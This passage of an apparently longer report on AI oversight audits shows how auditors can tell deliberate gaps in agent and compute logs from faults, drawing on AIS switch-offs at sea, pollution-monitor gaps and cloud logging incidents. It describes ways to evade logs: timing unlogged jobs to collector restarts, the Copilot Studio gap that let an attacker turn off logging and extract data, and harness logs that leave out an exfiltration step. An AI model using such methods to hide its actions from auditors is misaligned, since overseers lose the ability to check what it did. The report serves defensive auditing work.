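Suppose an account at Larkmoor has 20 gaps in its action log, and 4 of them are in a project that uses restricted medical records. The project holds 2% of the account's log entries, so chance would put 0.4 gaps there on average. The number of gaps in the project follows a binomial distribution with 20 trials and probability 0.02, which gives

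P(4 or more) = 1 − P(0) − P(1) − P(2) − P(3) = 1 − 0.6676 − 0.2725 − 0.0528 − 0.0065 ≈ 0.0006.

This apparently strong evidence that something about the project causes gaps depends on measuring exposure by the entries that arrived, as the fishing study does. If the project's logging is poor, its 2% of entries might represent 15% of the account's working time. We would then expect three gaps there by chance, and the probability of four or more would be 0.35.

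An auditor can avoid this problem by counting the entries that were due, for example under the heartbeat schedule, instead of those that arrived. Checking other accounts also helps, but if everyone on the medical project has extra gaps, the cause could be either a faulty log collector or a shared instruction to switch off logging.

### What happens after a thousand tests

If Larkmoor's 200 agents each work on five projects, the auditor has 1,000 combinations to test. At a threshold of 0.01, about ten of them will look suspicious even if innocent faults caused every gap. The p-value of 0.0006 for the account in the example also becomes less remarkable, because the chance that at least one of 1,000 such tests gives a value that low or lower is about 45%.

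Rodríguez and colleagues applied their 0.01 threshold separately to each vessel in each cell, so some of their significant gaps are probably chance clusters. This has little effect on the peak at 200 nautical miles, because chance clusters should not concentrate at that distance, but it would be a serious problem for an inspector deciding which vessel to board.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common remedy. It ranks all N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/N. It then accepts the results with the k smallest p-values. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false. With 1,000 tests, a single small p-value must be 0.00005 or lower to pass, so the medical project's 0.0006 would fail on its own but pass if eleven other tests had p-values at least as small. An auditor using random redistribution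 would also need far more than 1,000 repetitions, since 1,000 are too few to reliably distinguish 0.0006 from 0.00005.

Running fewer tests also helps. Before looking at any gaps, the auditor can list the few projects where hiding activity would be useful, then combine all accounts in one test for each project. Suppose the accounts together are expected to have eight gaps in the medical project but have 20. If the gaps are independent, the chance of 20 or more is about 1 in 4,000, and with only three projects, correcting for multiple tests makes little difference. The combined test can't identify the account responsible, but it gives the auditor a reason to look more closely at one project.

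### Gaps that cluster in time

Some of the best evidence that monitored parties choose when to stop recording comes from air pollution monitoring. Under the US Clean Air Act, state and local agencies run the monitors that show whether their own areas meet federal standards. Areas that fail face expensive restrictions on factories. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) typically lets each monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings per quarter and ignores the missing days.

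In September 2013, a politically motivated closure of lanes to the George Washington Bridge caused five days of traffic jams in New Jersey. A pollution monitor on a firehouse roof in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days, starting three days before the lanes closed. It was the monitor's longest gap in the decade since its installation. The EPA investigated and attributed the gap to an equipment malfunction.

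Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined whether the Jersey City air monitor tended to miss readings when officials expected high pollution. Local governments issue public pollution alerts based on their own forecasts, so the alert dates show when they expected bad air. Jersey City had 21 alert episodes between 2007 and 2014. Mu and colleagues compared the share of scheduled days that had a reading in the week around each alert to the share 11 to 30 days before and after it. The share was 88% outside the alert weeks, 10 percentage points lower during them, and about 28 points lower on the alert day itself.

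They then moved the 21 alerts to random dates 5,000 times. In 1.4% of these repetitions, the difference was at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. The method resembles the redistribution test, but it moves the alerts and leaves the gaps where they are. A two-week breakdown therefore stays in one piece, so its misses aren't wrongly treated as independent, as they are in the gap score.

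Mu and colleagues applied the test to 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. About 159 had p-values of 0.05 or lower, compared with about 68 expected by chance. The excess came from monitors that recorded less around alerts, as expected if gaps were used to hide readings, not from those that recorded more. Chance could account for roughly four in ten of the flagged monitors, so Mu and colleagues also used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

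The flagged monitors clustered by region, although the test did not use location. In the Phoenix area, 23 of 86 monitors were flagged, compared with about four expected by chance. Chicago, Sacramento and Philadelphia had many monitors but very few flagged ones. Monitors in counties that were violating federal standards, or had violated them before, were 6.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged. Both patterns suggest that decisions by particular agencies partly explain which monitors were flagged.

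EPA officials offered the innocent explanation that local agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to get them ready for the coming pollution. Mu and colleagues reply that, if so, the maintenance made the monitors miss the peaks. They also estimated the missing fine-particle readings from nearby monitors and a model based partly on satellite data. At the flagged monitors, very polluted days were more common among the missing days than among the recorded ones. The other monitors showed no such difference. This is good evidence that the gaps make the air look cleaner than it was, but it doesn't show what any official intended.

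The test also flagged some carbon monoxide monitors because they shut down for the season around the time of an alert. A stricter version avoids this problem by requiring the readings to recover afterwards. An auditor of agent logs would need the same precaution, since a company may happen to retire an agent in the week of an inspection.

For AI records, the pollution alerts could be replaced by the developer's calendar, which might list inspections, safety reviews and the starts of large training runs. The auditor should choose the relevant dates before looking at the gaps, and would need a long record. The Jersey City result depended on 21 alerts over seven years. A 30-day audit at Larkmoor might include four weekly safety reviews, and the single blank trace on day 11 can't form a cluster.

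Mu and colleagues suggest removing the incentive to hide readings by filling in missing ones with estimates. They point to the EPA's Acid Rain Program, which requires power plants to measure their emissions continuously. If a plant records less than 90% of its hourly sulphur dioxide readings, the missing hours are filled with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. Measurement systems in the programme captured about 99.4% of readings between 2015 and 2019. A similar rule for AI developers could count unexplained chip-hours as the most strictly regulated use. A developer would gain nothing by leaving them out of the log, though it would also be penalised for honest faults.

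People can also take advantage of gaps they did not create. Some American pollution monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule known in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that the air near them was significantly worse on the other five days. A clustering test would not flag these gaps, because they follow the schedule. Similarly, if Larkmoor's log collector restarts at 03:00 every Sunday, an engineer who knows this could run a short unlogged job during the restart, and the gap would look like routine maintenance.

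## Telling faults from deliberate switching-off, and lawful reasons from unlawful ones

A patrol can use clusters of gaps to choose where to go, but an inspector deciding which vessel to board has to judge individual gaps. Welch and colleagues built a classifier to tell deliberate gaps from faults, and Global Fishing Watch still uses its rules. Even when the classifier correctly labels a gap as deliberate, the crew may have had a lawful reason for switching off its transponder.

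### A rule for recognising a switched-off transponder

Welch and colleagues worked with 28 billion AIS messages from 2017 to 2019, about 3.7 billion of them from fishing vessels. They first excluded gaps that would be hard to explain, keeping only those that lasted at least 12 hours and began more than 50 nautical miles from shore, in waters where satellites receive more than ten positions per vessel per day. Shorter gaps are weak evidence of deliberate switching-off because the number of satellites overhead varies so much from hour to hour.

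They then classified each remaining gap as suspected disabling if satellites had received at least 14 positions from the vessel in the 12 hours before it. That is a rate of 28 positions a day, nearly three times the minimum for the area. If positions kept arriving at random times at that rate, the chance of receiving none in the next 12 hours would be e⁻¹⁴, or about one in 1.2 million. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for such a gap, so something about the ship or its reception must have changed.

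Welch and colleagues' rule can't distinguish a transponder that failed from one that the captain switched off. Their list of technical causes covers only reception problems, whereas Ford and colleagues also include poor equipment on the vessel. A transponder that fails in mid-ocean after a day of good reception would therefore meet the rule.

The rule also misses vessels whose signals seldom get through. If satellites receive only one position an hour from a vessel, or 12 in 12 hours, no gap in its record can count as suspected disabling, however long it lasts.

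Welch and colleagues chose the number 14 by testing a range of thresholds against a labelled set of gaps. They compared the thresholds by their F0.5 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged gaps that are in fact deliberate, with recall, the share of deliberate gaps that the rule flags:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall).

This score gives precision more weight than recall, so it favours a cautious rule that misses many switch-offs over a sensitive one that raises many false alarms. The best rule scored 0.739, with a precision of 0.86 and a false-positive rate (the share of innocent gaps it wrongly flags) of 3.72%. Across the dataset, it flagged 55,368 gaps from 5,269 vessel identity numbers. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in the study waters had at least one flagged gap.

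### How reliable the labels are

All of these scores depend on knowing which gaps in the test set were deliberate. The labelled gaps came from exactEarth, a company with its own AIS satellites, while the main data came from two other satellite companies, so the labels were probably made by comparing the networks. If exactEarth received a vessel's signal during a gap in the other companies' data, the transponder was on and the gap was not deliberate. If exactEarth received nothing either, the vessel had probably stopped transmitting.

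Such a comparison is good evidence that a gap was innocent, but weaker evidence that it was deliberate, since no network can hear a broken transponder. If the labels do rest on it, 0.86 is the share of flagged gaps in which the ship really went quiet. The share in which somebody chose to go quiet would be lower. The difference may be small, because a unit that breaks at sea will often stay silent until the ship reaches port, and many of the flagged gaps end long before that. (This last point is a guess about repairs, and a loose power cable would be an exception.)

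Global Fishing Watch's *Data Caveats*, the notes to its public data, list the same conditions and call all such events "apparent rather than certain". According to the notes, the classifier still uses reception estimates from 2017 to 2019. If reception has worsened in an area since then, the classifier could now mislabel ordinary signal losses there as switch-offs. The 14-position rule reduces this risk somewhat because it uses the vessel's own reception just before the gap.

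### When deliberate gaps are rare

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all gaps that are in fact deliberate. The figures that follow are an approximate reconstruction from the published scores, not results that Welch and colleagues reported. Putting their precision and F0.5 score into the formula gives

0.739 = 1.075 × recall / (0.215 + recall), so recall ≈ 0.47.

The rule therefore catches about 47% of deliberate gaps and misses the rest. If b is the base rate, then

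precision = 0.47b / (0.47b + 0.0372(1 − b)).

A precision of 0.86 requires b to be about 0.33, so about a third of the gaps in the test set were deliberate. The table shows what the results would be of applying the same rule to 10,000 gaps at lower base rates.

| Base rate | Deliberate gaps flagged | Innocent gaps flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 33%, as in the test set | 1,540 | 250 | 86% |
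| 10% | 473 | 335 | 59% |
| 5% | 236 | 353 | 40% |
| 1% | 47 | 368 | 11% |

The rule is the same in every row. At a base rate of 1%, it still catches nearly half of the deliberate gaps, but almost nine in ten of its alarms are false. The calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same in a new setting, which is reasonable if only the proportions of the different kinds of gap change. If the kinds themselves change, for example because a new satellite fails in a new way, all the figures may be wrong.

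The true share of gaps at sea that are deliberate is hard to establish. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes 11 to 16% of unseen hours to disabling, but the share of gaps could differ because deliberate gaps may be longer or shorter than accidental ones. The estimate also uses Welch and colleagues' dataset, so it isn't an independent check on their classifier.

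The share of gaps that the rule flags is a better guide to the base rate of deliberate gaps. If no gaps were deliberate, the rule would still flag 3.7% of them. If it flags 6%, the base rate is roughly (0.06 − 0.037) / (0.47 − 0.037), or 5%. This estimate becomes useless at low base rates. At a base rate of 1%, the rule flags 4.2% of gaps, and a small error in the false-positive rate could account for the whole excess over 3.7%.

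Users of the data need the unflagged gaps to do this calculation. According to *Gaps*, Global Fishing Watch's guide to its database, the main table holds only events marked "yes" in a field for likely disabling. A separate table contains all gaps of six hours or more. An analyst who uses only the main table sees 55,000 apparent switch-offs and cannot estimate how many were probably flagged by mistake.

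An AI auditor should expect only a small share of gaps to be deliberate, because computer systems lose records all the time. Suppose Larkmoor has 400 gaps in a month and four of them are deliberate. A classifier as good as the maritime one would flag about 17 gaps, of which two would be deliberate. The classifier would still be useful, because checking 17 gaps is much less work than checking 400. But an auditor who accused 17 engineers on the basis of those flags would be wrong about 15 of them.

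### Why crews switch off

To study motives, Welch and colleagues compared squares of sea, a quarter of a degree on each side, that had at least one suspected switch-off with an equal number that had fishing but no switch-offs. They trained boosted regression trees, a type of model that adds up many small decision trees, to tell the two groups apart.

The model used eight properties of each square. Four concerned human activity: distance to shore, distance to reported pirate attacks, distance to protected areas, and the hours that refrigerated cargo ships spent loitering there. These ships collect catch from fishing boats at sea, a practice called transshipment. It saves the boats a trip to port but makes it easier to mix illegal catch with legal. The other four indicated good fishing grounds. One was chlorophyll, which is high where plankton is plentiful.

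| Fleet | Strongest predictor of switch-offs | Relative importance | Motive it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vessels | Loitering cargo ships | 49% | Hiding transshipment |
| Squid boats | Loitering cargo ships | 37% | Hiding transshipment |
| Longliners | Distance to shore, with a peak near 200 nautical miles | 33% | Hiding border crossings |
| Trawlers | Chlorophyll | 50% | Hiding good grounds from rivals |
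| Tuna purse seiners | Pirate attacks nearby | 22% | Safety |

The percentages measure how much each property contributes to the model's predictions. They don't mean that 49% of crews were hiding a transfer of fish. Exposure is also a problem, as in the redistribution test. A square falls in the first group if it records at least one switch-off in three years, and a square with heavy fishing has many more chances to record one. Cargo ships loiter where the fleets are, and the fleets go where there is plankton, so some of the apparent effect of loitering and plankton probably reflects the amount of fishing.

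More than half of the squid boats' switch-offs took place close enough to a loitering cargo ship for a transfer. Only 11% of EEZs have boundaries that two countries dispute, but switch-offs were twice as likely in or beside those zones as the amount of fishing there would suggest. Because this comparison accounts for fishing activity, it is stronger evidence than the finding that 96% of the switch-offs beside an EEZ were beside a foreign one, since distant-water fleets spend most of their time near other countries' zones. Welch and colleagues found no relationship between switch-offs and areas where fishing is banned, which is another reason to doubt the clusters that Rodríguez and colleagues reported at protected areas.

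The trawlers off Alaska are the clearest case of an innocent motive. They switch off AIS often enough to make the area one of the world's four hot spots for the practice, but American authorities track them throughout using VMS, which crews can't legally disable and other boats can't receive. Switching off AIS therefore hides a trawler from its competitors but hardly at all from the regulator. Welch and colleagues conclude that the crews are probably protecting good fishing grounds. They infer this from who loses sight of the vessel, without knowing what the crew intended.

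### Deliberate but lawful

The trawler *Oyang 77* switched off its AIS nine times beside Argentina's EEZ before the country's coast guard caught it and it faced charges of fishing illegally in Argentine waters. The vessel *Lu Rong Yuan Yu 668* did so twice before its capture for the same offence. These cases show that crews do use switch-offs to hide illegal fishing, but they give little evidence of how often, because Welch and colleagues picked them from vessels that had already been caught. A fair test would be to follow every vessel that switched off its AIS in the same waters and count how many fished illegally.

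In a third case, the gap looked just as suspicious but turned out to be lawful. A fishing vessel turned off its AIS but left on a transmitter attached to its fishing gear, so its movements remained visible. It met a refrigerated cargo ship, and the fishing vessel's flag state, the country where it is registered, later confirmed that the vessel had transferred its catch to the cargo ship. Both ships had permission to do this. An inspector with only the fishing vessel's AIS record would have had good reason to suspect a hidden, unauthorised transfer.

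Rules on AIS differ by region, flag, fishing body and size of vessel, which makes unlawful switch-offs hard to identify. Welch and colleagues could not confirm that any particular switch-off was illegal. Tyler Clavelle, one of Welch's co-authors, notes in Global Fishing Watch's explainer that some rules expressly allow crews to switch off AIS in waters with many pirates. A vessel that enters a foreign zone during a gap may also have the right to fish there under an access agreement, which is hard to check because governments often keep these agreements secret.

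Clavelle told the Global Seafood Alliance, an industry body, that a switch-off marks a period that deserves a closer look but does not directly imply illegal fishing. A port inspector can look up the vessel and ask the crew what it was doing then. The U.S. Coast Guard has used the data to plan patrols, which led it to board more vessels and find more violations. That is encouraging, but it would find more violations by boarding more vessels even if it chose them at random.

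### Innocent gaps in the records of AI systems

Large computer systems lose records even when nobody is trying to hide anything. At about 23:00 UTC on 2 September 2024, some of the programs that upload Microsoft's log data began to malfunction. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs*, a fix for a bug in the company's log collection service had exposed a different bug in those programs. The incomplete records included sign-in logs from Entra, which controls who can log in to a customer's systems, and alerts from Sentinel, which looks for intruders. Microsoft detected the fault on 5 September and took another two weeks to introduce a partial workaround, which was to keep restarting the programs or their servers. It could not recover some of the data.

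Business Insider saw a notice telling customers that the fault lasted from 2 to 19 September. The security company Mitiga says in *How missing logs impact cloud security* that it lasted until 3 October for some services. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it fixed the problem by undoing a change to the service, and that no security breach was involved. This is Microsoft's own account, but many unrelated services and customers started losing records at the same moment, which supports it.

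Even so, an intruder who signed in during those weeks may have left no record, without having to touch a log.

Another fault in Microsoft's cloud shows how a software update can produce a gap that starts and ends abruptly. An incident report on Graphisoft's status page describes an update that reached groups of machines one after another. Updated machines stored a setting in a form that machines not yet updated misread as "off", so those machines stopped forwarding some measurements to the log. In one American region the gap lasted about 24 hours, until the last machines received the update. Nobody had set an alarm for a drop in data volume, and the update moved on to another region before anyone noticed. An auditor who had only the log would have seen one type of record stop and later resume, much as if somebody had switched it off and on again.

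Some gaps also close when delayed records arrive. Datadog's *Periodic network interruption communicating with multiple Azure regions* (2025) describes a network fault during which the monitoring company's software buffered records and sent them late. Datadog warned that the delay might set off false alerts. An auditor can avoid such alerts by waiting before counting a record as missing.

Gaps in compute records have a different cause: the work itself stops. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a training job on up to 16,384 chips stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions and attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, Larkmoor's 5,000-chip training run would have about 70 unexpected ones in a month.

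Meta's job was doing useful training for more than 90% of the period, so it lost less than 17 minutes per interruption on average, and most interruptions must have been short. A six-hour gap like the one at Larkmoor on day 11 is more than 20 times that average, so the auditor should ask for a repair record before accepting that a routine crash caused it.

### A fault that looks like an attack

The most instructive fault is in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. Microsoft's documentation lists the administrative actions the system records. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a simple check of that list. The researchers created an agent, performed the listed actions, waited 24 hours for slow records to arrive and searched the log.

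The log did not record when somebody changed an agent's login requirements or conversation log settings, shared the agent with other users, or published a new version of it. An attacker with editing rights could therefore have removed the login requirement, turned off the conversation log, published the altered agent and extracted its data as an anonymous user, without any of these steps leaving the expected record.

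Datadog Security Labs reported the problem on 2 September 2025, and Microsoft fixed all four kinds of record by early October. In November two of them were missing again, and by January one of those appeared some of the time. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the fault.

An auditor who took selective gaps as a sign of intent would have been misled here. The log omitted exactly the actions an attacker would most want to hide but still recorded harmless ones, such as the creation of an agent. Nothing in Datadog Security Labs' account suggests that anyone intended this. The gap also had no start or end time for an auditor to notice, because the records were missing from an otherwise busy log. The researchers found it only because they knew what they had done and could check the log for it.

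### Records that an operator may lawfully omit

A company may also have good reason to switch off the conversation log in Copilot Studio. If an agent answers employees' questions about their health, its operator may turn off the log to protect the employees' privacy. The attack above includes the same step, and the log setting looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an auditor needs to know who changed the setting, whether that person had permission and what else changed at the same time.

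Privacy rules usually justify deleting what somebody wrote, but much less often justify deleting the record that a conversation took place. An operator could remove the text and keep the entry's number, its time and the reason for the removal. The auditor would then know how many conversations had been removed and under which rule. If the operator deletes the whole entry without such a note, the auditor can't tell whether it was deleted for privacy or to hide misconduct.

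Retention limits remove the oldest records from a log. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft raised the default retention period for its audit logs from 90 to 180 days, after criticism over a break-in at American government agencies and other organisations. With a 180-day limit, an auditor who arrives in December will find nothing from May, even if the operator followed every rule. Microsoft had also reserved some kinds of log for customers who paid for a premium service, so a company on the cheaper service would have had no such records to hand over. An auditor can recognise these omissions because they apply to everyone on the same terms and follow a policy that existed before the audit. If the operator shortened the retention period a week after an audit was announced, that would be grounds for suspicion.

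Redactions are gaps in what the public sees of an audit. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined non-public data from the AI developer Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers.

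METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it notes that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing their content. Readers know roughly what is missing, who removed it and why. They can't check the conclusions and have to trust METR, which saw the evidence. But they are much better off than an inspector dealing with a silent ship, because nobody outside the crew knows what happened there.

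A developer with the power to redact could use it to influence a review's conclusions as well as to protect its secrets. There is some evidence that this did not happen here. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day under the same terms, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company is unlikely to use its redaction rights to obtain that second finding.

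Redactions can also be minor. In a public comment on METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato listed the redactions as details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report, and wrote that none affected the conclusions. But a list of redactions covers only what somebody cut from a finished text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns an earlier Anthropic report. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, yet Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

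### Signs of a fault and signs of a decision

The cases at sea and in the cloud suggest some features that an auditor can check, but nobody appears to have measured how well these features work on AI logs.

| What to check | Points towards a fault | Points towards a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Which other records stopped | Everything on the same machine, service or region | One account or project, while its neighbours continued |
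| The hours before the gap | Records were already arriving late or incomplete | Records arrived normally until the last moment |
| What changed when it began | A crash, a repair or a software update | A change of settings by an identifiable account |
| What ended it | A restart or a fix, perhaps followed by delayed records | The end of a particular task |
| Who lost sight of the activity | Everyone, including the operator's own engineers | Only the people entitled to check |
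| When the operator reported it | Before anyone asked | Only after the auditor found it |

No single row is enough to tell a fault from deliberate switching-off. Welch and colleagues' rule relies on the record being normal until the last moment, but a sudden crash produces the same pattern. The Copilot Studio fault affected only certain actions, as a deliberate omission might. Many records can also stop together without any machine failing, if a manager orders a whole department to switch off its logs.

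The third row is probably the most useful, because AI systems can provide evidence here that ships rarely do. A settings log may show which account turned off a trace and exactly when. This would settle whether the gap was deliberate, if the account's owner really made the change and the settings log is complete. In Copilot Studio, the settings log was incomplete because it didn't record the change that turned off another log. Operators who want to be able to prove their innocence should therefore keep the history of logging settings where the people who change those settings can't edit it.

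The fifth row still matters after an auditor has proved that someone switched off a log deliberately. If Larkmoor's engineers turned off a detailed trace to save storage but left running a gateway log that the auditor can read, they concealed little from the auditor. Their case would resemble that of the Alaskan trawlers. If they turned off both for the same six hours, saving storage would be a much less convincing explanation.

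On day 11 the auditor would begin with the first row. If many other agents' traces also went blank at 02:00, a failed log collector would be the leading explanation for the blank trace, though it would not explain why the scheduler shows no job on 800 accelerators. If only this agent's trace went blank, the auditor would check whether its logging settings had changed and whether it had been given any task. Two records that stop and resume at the same times suggest a common cause, but a planned maintenance window would explain the match as well as an unlogged job would.

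### The missing test set

To turn these features into a classifier with a known error rate, researchers would need AI log gaps with known causes. No public collection of gaps labelled as deliberate or accidental appears to exist. Shaw's experiments with Oathpost supply something like accidental gaps, because Shaw caused each database crash and network failure and knew exactly when it happened. To produce deliberate gaps, a company could ask a team to run unlogged jobs and switch off traces at times the auditor doesn't know, then see which gaps the auditor picks out.

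Staged gaps would have better labels than the maritime test set, because the people who made them could state what they did. But the gaps might be too easy to find if the team lacked the time or motive to imitate a real fault. Precision would also depend on the share of deliberate gaps the designers chose to include. If that share were half, a classifier with the maritime recall and false-positive rate would reach a precision of about 93%. At a company where 1% of gaps are deliberate, only one in nine of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. Auditors can therefore reuse the recall and false-positive rate, but they need to estimate the base rate separately for each company.

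## Checking a gap against a record the monitored party does not write

A settings log can show who turned off a trace, but those people may also control the log. An auditor therefore needs a second record of the same activity, written by someone or something the monitored party does not control. At sea, satellites can supply one. *A Synergic Integration of AIS Data and SAR Imagery to Monitor Fisheries* calls AIS and VMS cooperative systems because the vessel reports on itself. Radar and cameras are non-cooperative because they can detect a ship that reports nothing.

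### How satellites find silent ships

A radar satellite sends pulses towards the sea and measures the echoes. Open water returns little of the pulse and a ship returns much more, so a ship appears as a bright spot, even at night or through cloud. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, searched about 750,000 of these images. Their program flagged a pixel if its brightness x met the condition

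x > μ + nσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the brightness of the surrounding water. They set n between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the period, so that the program always found about 60% of vessels 15 to 20 m long. A neural network then discarded false detections and estimated each ship's length.

Paolo and colleagues then had to work out which of these ships were broadcasting. An AIS position is rarely recorded at exactly the same time as the image, so they estimated where each broadcasting ship probably was when the satellite passed. They scored every pairing of a ship and a bright spot by multiplying three numbers: the probability that the ship was at that spot, the probability that radar would detect it, and a factor for how well the lengths of the ship and the spot agreed.

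Paolo and colleagues then needed a minimum score for accepting a match. If the minimum is too low, a silent ship can be matched to a nearby ship's AIS signal and counted as broadcasting, while too high a minimum makes broadcasting ships look silent. They calculated that about 17 million AIS-equipped ships should have appeared in the images, and chose the minimum score that produced that many matches. This keeps the total about right, but any single match can still be wrong.

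Other satellites carry night-time sensors that can detect some fishing vessels by their lamps, according to *Vessel detection and classification from spaceborne optical images*, a survey of the field. The method works best for squid boats, which use bright lamps to attract their catch, but each pixel of the newer sensor covers 375 to 750 m. Ordinary optical images show much finer detail but require daylight and a clear sky.

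### What the images found

Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea*, combined AIS, radar, night lights and optical images. They found more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin fishing illegally in North Korean waters in 2017 and more than 700 in 2018.

Paolo and colleagues later found that most of the undisclosed fishing around the Korean Peninsula was on its western side, whereas earlier work had found it in the eastern waters. From 2017 to 2019, the western waters had the highest density of fishing vessels in the world, at about 40 per 1,000 km². The number of vessels peaked each May, when China bans fishing in its own waters, and fell by 85% when North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic. This timing suggests that the boats came from China, which radar cannot show directly.

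Paolo and colleagues estimate that 72 to 76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked between 2017 and 2021, compared with 21 to 30% of other vessels. The untracked vessels were unevenly distributed. In AIS data alone, Europe and Asia appear to have similar amounts of fishing, but 70% of the fishing vessels in the radar images were in Asia.

"Not publicly tracked" means only that no AIS track matched the ship. Many of these vessels are not required to carry AIS, and others broadcast where satellites receive signals poorly. Welch and colleagues estimate that suspected switch-offs hide up to 6% of the activity of fishing vessels that use AIS. The two studies cover different waters, but the contrast suggests that far more fishing goes unseen because boats never broadcast than because crews switch AIS off. The worst offenders may also leave no gaps to study. Kroodsma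 and colleagues (2022) report in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* that only a handful of the few hundred vessels on the international list of illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing vessels broadcast AIS in 2020 and 2021.

Two studies in the same July 2025 issue of *Science* used radar to count fishing vessels in marine protected areas and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (Raynor et al., 2025) covered areas that ban industrial fishing, 1,380 in all according to UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing*. In the 455 areas with the most frequent images, radar found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 km². The average density of fishing vessels in strongly protected areas was one ninth of that in unprotected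 coastal waters. AIS had missed almost 90% of the fishing vessels that radar detected.

*Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) reports that industrial fishing vessels were present in 47% of coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024. AIS had no track for 67% of the detections, and for 80% of those in the category of protected area with the strictest rules.

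The findings are compatible because Seguin and colleagues included many areas that allow fishing and counted the areas with vessels, whereas Raynor and colleagues measured vessels per square kilometre. A large area with very few ships can still count as fished. A ban probably keeps out mainly the crews who obey rules and broadcast, so most of the few ships that remain don't broadcast. The untracked share in strict areas can therefore be high without much hidden fishing.

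A second record also has an expected reporting rate, and a lack of entries in it means little where that rate is low. When Raynor and colleagues added protected areas with fewer satellite images, for a total of 638, the share with no detections rose from 25% to 42%. UC Santa Barbara presents this as further evidence that the areas contain little fishing, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because a satellite that images an area only once is likely to find it empty even if ships visit regularly.

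### What an image leaves open

Radar misses most boats under 15 m and many somewhat larger ones. Paolo and colleagues estimate that they detected about 80% of vessels between 25 and 50 m long and over 95% of longer ones, but a smaller share where ships were less than 1 km apart. They excluded waters within 1 km of shore, and the satellites they used do not cover most of the open ocean.

Two radar satellites together imaged coastal waters only about once every six days, so a 24-hour AIS gap had roughly a one in six chance of coinciding with an image, and a 12-hour gap one in twelve. This makes radar much more useful for measuring how many silent ships an area contains than for explaining a particular gap. The orbits are also predictable, so a captain could time a gap to fall between passes.

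A bright spot on a radar image doesn't show a ship's name, flag or licence, or what the ship is doing. Paolo and colleagues' classifier separated fishing vessels from others by their length and surroundings, such as water depth and distance to port, and was right about 90% of the time on test data. Even a correctly classified fishing vessel may only have been passing through. Seguin and Mouillot address this in *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*. They compared radar detections in protected areas with fishing hours estimated from AIS and found the two highly correlated. This supports using detections to estimate the amount of fishing in an area, but the correlation would be poor evidence that any one ship was fishing.

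Somebody usually has to go and look. *Illegal Fishing Is Thriving in African Waters* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a patrol boat intercepted three trawlers in a marine reserve off Gabon after analysts at Global Fishing Watch used satellite data to work out where to search. None of the trawlers had a valid licence.

Sometimes a crew leaves a second record by accident. The fishing vessel that transferred its catch with its AIS off could be tracked only by the transmitter on its gear, which Welch and colleagues presume was there to avoid losing expensive equipment. An auditor may also find records that a developer has not thought about, such as invoices or the history of a code repository, but can't plan an audit around them.

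### Why an intact log can be incomplete

AI companies often offer signed or hash-chained logs as evidence. A hash chain, like the one in Oathpost, exposes later changes to a log, and a digital signature shows who vouched for the entries. Nian and colleagues grade logs on a four-step scale: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The scale measures only integrity, so a log with the highest grade can still omit half of what the agent did.

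In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested how well a hash chain protects a log's integrity by editing, deleting and reordering entries at ten places in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain caught every change except an edit or deletion of the final entry, which has no later entry to expose the change. They caught those too by computing a summary code for every batch of 100 entries.

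A dishonest operator might instead keep two internally consistent versions of a log and show each to a different auditor. Bindschaedler and colleagues caught this in all ten of their tests by publishing the batch codes on a public blockchain, where the operator cannot replace them. The whole system produced no false alarms and added about 48 millionths of a second per entry.

Yet Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly say that they do not aim for completeness. If an action never reaches the recorder, there is no entry to protect. Suppose an agent reads a file, copies it to an outside server and deletes the copy. A harness that records only the first and last steps can chain and sign those two entries, and every check will pass even though the log omits the transfer.

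Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that better checks on the same log cannot solve this. They consider a claim such as "every action the agent took was allowed" and a "sound" rule for judging it, meaning one that never gives a wrong verdict.

1. Imagine a month in which the agent takes only allowed actions and the harness records them all.
2. Imagine a second month that is identical except for one forbidden action. The harness omits it, and no other record available to the auditor changes.
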